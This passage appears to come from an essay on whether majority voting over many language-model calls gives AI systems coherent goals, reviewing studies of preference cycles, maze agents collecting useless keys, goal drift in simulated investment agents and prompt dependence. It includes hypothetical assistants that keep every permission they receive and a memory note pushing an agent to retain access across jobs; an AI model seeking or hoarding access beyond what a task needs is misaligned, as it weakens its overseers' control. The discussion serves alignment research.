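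Later work has repeated the main result. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found that, across seven newer models and four subjects, a single ranking per model and subject predicted 94.4% of new choices on average. But the paper also reports a gap between these rankings and the models' behaviour. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found that the preferences a model reveals by choosing between uncertain outcomes describe its later actions much better than the preferences it states. A consistent ranking of stated preferences may therefore be only weakly related to what an agent does.

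A model's ranking of outcomes can have no cycles and still make no sense. For example, a model could consistently prefer saving ten lives to saving a hundred. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) proposes a stricter test that uses versions of Mazeika's outcomes that range from least to most desirable.

Cycles are more common in some other tasks. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) had models judge which of two long answers to a question was better. Their judgements formed cycles at a rate of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

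*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) challenges the idea that each model's choices reflect a single ranking plus random noise. The researchers had seven open models compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of atoms, and people whom a runaway car might hit. In the car dilemmas, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B usually sacrificed a male athlete to save a male executive, the executive to save an old woman, and the old woman to save the athlete. Taking a majority vote on each pair would make these circular choices nearly certain.

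Most of Chawla and colleagues' evidence comes from a broader test, which also counts milder inconsistencies. Suppose a model prefers A to B 70% of the time, B to C 70% of the time, and A to C only 60% of the time. If the noise were the same for every option, the last figure should be at least 70%. The researchers found more such violations than noise could explain for nearly every model and task, even when they held the wording and order fixed. Voting would hide this inconsistency, because the majority still ranks the options A, B, C. Mazeika's formula also allows it, since the amount of noise can differ between outcomes. The GPT-OSS cycle is the stronger objection to the formula, because the formula cannot produce a cycle among majority choices.

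Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model contains several rankings, each internally consistent, and uses different ones in different calls. This produces the cycle among the caterers. They estimate that GPT-OSS 20B uses the equivalent of nearly four rankings in the car dilemmas, while one is enough for Google's Gemma 4 31B.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) also found inconsistency, but little evidence that it arises because models sample from several consistent rankings. The paper tested five models on 12 sets of moral choices, which varied in severity and in the order of the options. No model's choices fitted a single ranking in all 12 sets. In 36 of the 60 combinations of model and set, the model's more common choice on each pair did fit a single ranking, so voting would bring that ranking out more clearly. In the other 24, voting on each pair would probably produce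 choices that no single ranking explains.

### When one aim is usually the majority choice

Voting can still make a system look much more like one that pursues a goal. If the model chooses to gain access more often than not in many different situations, voting makes that choice much more consistent, as with the assistant that kept all ten permissions.

One measure of whether behaviour reflects a coherent goal is how well that goal predicts it. Suppose an observer guesses that the assistant will always take the option that gives it more access. In some situations the assistant takes that option in 60% of single calls, and in the rest it does so in 40%.

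| Share of situations with the 60% rate | Guess correct, one call per decision | Guess correct, 101 votes per decision |
|---|---|---|
| All | 60% | 98% |
| 70% | 54% | 69% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

With more votes, the guess's success rate approaches the share of situations in which most of the model's answers choose to gain access. Voting therefore makes the supposed aim a much better explanation if that share is high, but no better if it is one half.

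Whether a better prediction means the system has a goal depends on what a goal is. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that treating a complex system as having goals is useful if it helps us predict what the system will do. By that standard, voting can give a system a goal that its single calls hardly had. A stricter standard requires something inside the system that represents the goal and guides its actions. Voting happens outside the model, so it cannot add such a representation to the calls.

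Even on Dennett's view, an aim attributed to a system has to predict its choices in situations the observer has not yet seen. Any repeatable system perfectly fits the aim of doing whatever most of its calls choose, so attributing that aim to it adds no information. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes a similar point about theories of rational choice: coherence alone is little evidence of which goals an advanced AI system is likely to pursue.

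Mazeika's rankings give some evidence about whether models aim for power. The models moderately favoured outcomes that gave an AI power without coercion, and this preference did not change with model size. Larger models more strongly opposed outcomes that gave an AI coercive power. However, these are stated preferences, and an assistant could reject coercion in a questionnaire but still keep every permission it receives.

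### A maze with a useless key

A tester has to change the situation to tell a goal from a fixed habit. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* noted that a simple response to a stimulus looks goal-directed only in a narrow set of circumstances. For example, a thermostat appears to aim at a warm room until someone puts a lamp next to its sensor and the room goes cold.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, made such changes to mazes. Their agent, which ran on GPT-OSS-20B, saw the whole maze as text and moved one square at a time towards a target. It made more mistakes in mazes that were larger or had more walls. But rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the target, made no significant difference. This suggests that the agent was heading for the target rather than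 following a habit such as moving up and to the right.

Some mazes also contained a key. When the agent needed the key to open a door, it reached the target in every run. When there was no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves went towards the key. In another maze, two equally short paths led to the target and one had a useless key on it. The agent collected the key in 67.3% of runs.

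Voting would exaggerate the difference in the agent's behaviour between these two mazes. If single calls chose whole routes at the measured rates, an agent that followed the majority of 101 calls would almost never fetch the useless key in the maze without a door, but would choose the path with the key over 99.9% of the time in the maze with two paths. Someone who saw only the second maze might conclude that the agent's goal was to collect keys, when it had only a mild preference between two equally good routes.

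Arghal and colleagues also recovered a rough map of the maze from the model's internal activity, including the positions of the agent and the target. The agent's moves were broadly consistent with this map. This is better evidence of goal-directed behaviour than repetition is, and it applies to single calls.

### Goal drift

An agent with a goal should also keep it over time. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this with agents that managed a simulated investment fund. In one version, the prompt told the agent to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, while emails and news articles pressed it to pursue profit. Another version reversed the two goals.

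The team measured goal drift as the drop in the share of the budget that went to suitable stocks. If an agent put 80% of its budget into them without pressure and 60% under pressure, its score was 0.2. With a plain statement of the goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. A more forceful statement of the goal reduced drift significantly for every model. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but all four models drifted to some degree. In the version published later that year, Arike and colleagues add that the agents' stated goals drifted along with their behaviour. The models date from 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to current agents.

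Voting would not remove this pressure, because every call would read the same emails and trading history, but it would make the change in purchases more abrupt. Suppose the pressure gradually raises the share of calls that choose unsuitable stocks from 10% to 90%. An agent that makes one call per purchase drifts gradually, but one that takes 101 votes per purchase keeps almost entirely to its original goal until the share reaches about 40%, and has almost entirely abandoned it by 60%. Monitoring the vote counts would therefore give much earlier warning of the change than monitoring only the purchases.

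### Disagreement between calls and dependence on the prompt

Researchers who deny that composite agents have coherent goals point to disagreement between repeated calls, the effect of the prompt, or both. Voting weakens the first argument, because repeated runs of a voting system hardly differ unless a decision is close to a tie. But this consistency does not show that the system has a stable aim, as the example of the assistant that kept changing caterers illustrates.

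The argument that behaviour depends on the prompt still applies under voting, because all the calls in a vote share one prompt. Voting can even strengthen the argument. In Buchan's experiment on agreement with opinions, the rates were 93% with the casual prompt and 5% with the neutral one, and a majority vote over five answers would widen that gap to 99.7% and 0.1%. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) likewise argues that the context in which a model is deployed reshapes its preferences and values. A voting system could therefore consistently show one preference as a customer service agent and the opposite one as a research assistant.

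This gives less protection when the prompts are similar. Designers of composite agents often put the same instructions and memory file into every prompt, and this shared text can encourage the same behaviour in many situations. For example, if an assistant's memory file notes that losing access delayed the last project, the note could raise the chance that a single answer favours keeping permissions to more than half in every later job. The assistant's choices would then favour the same outcome across jobs because they depend on the prompt, and voting would make it choose that outcome almost every time.
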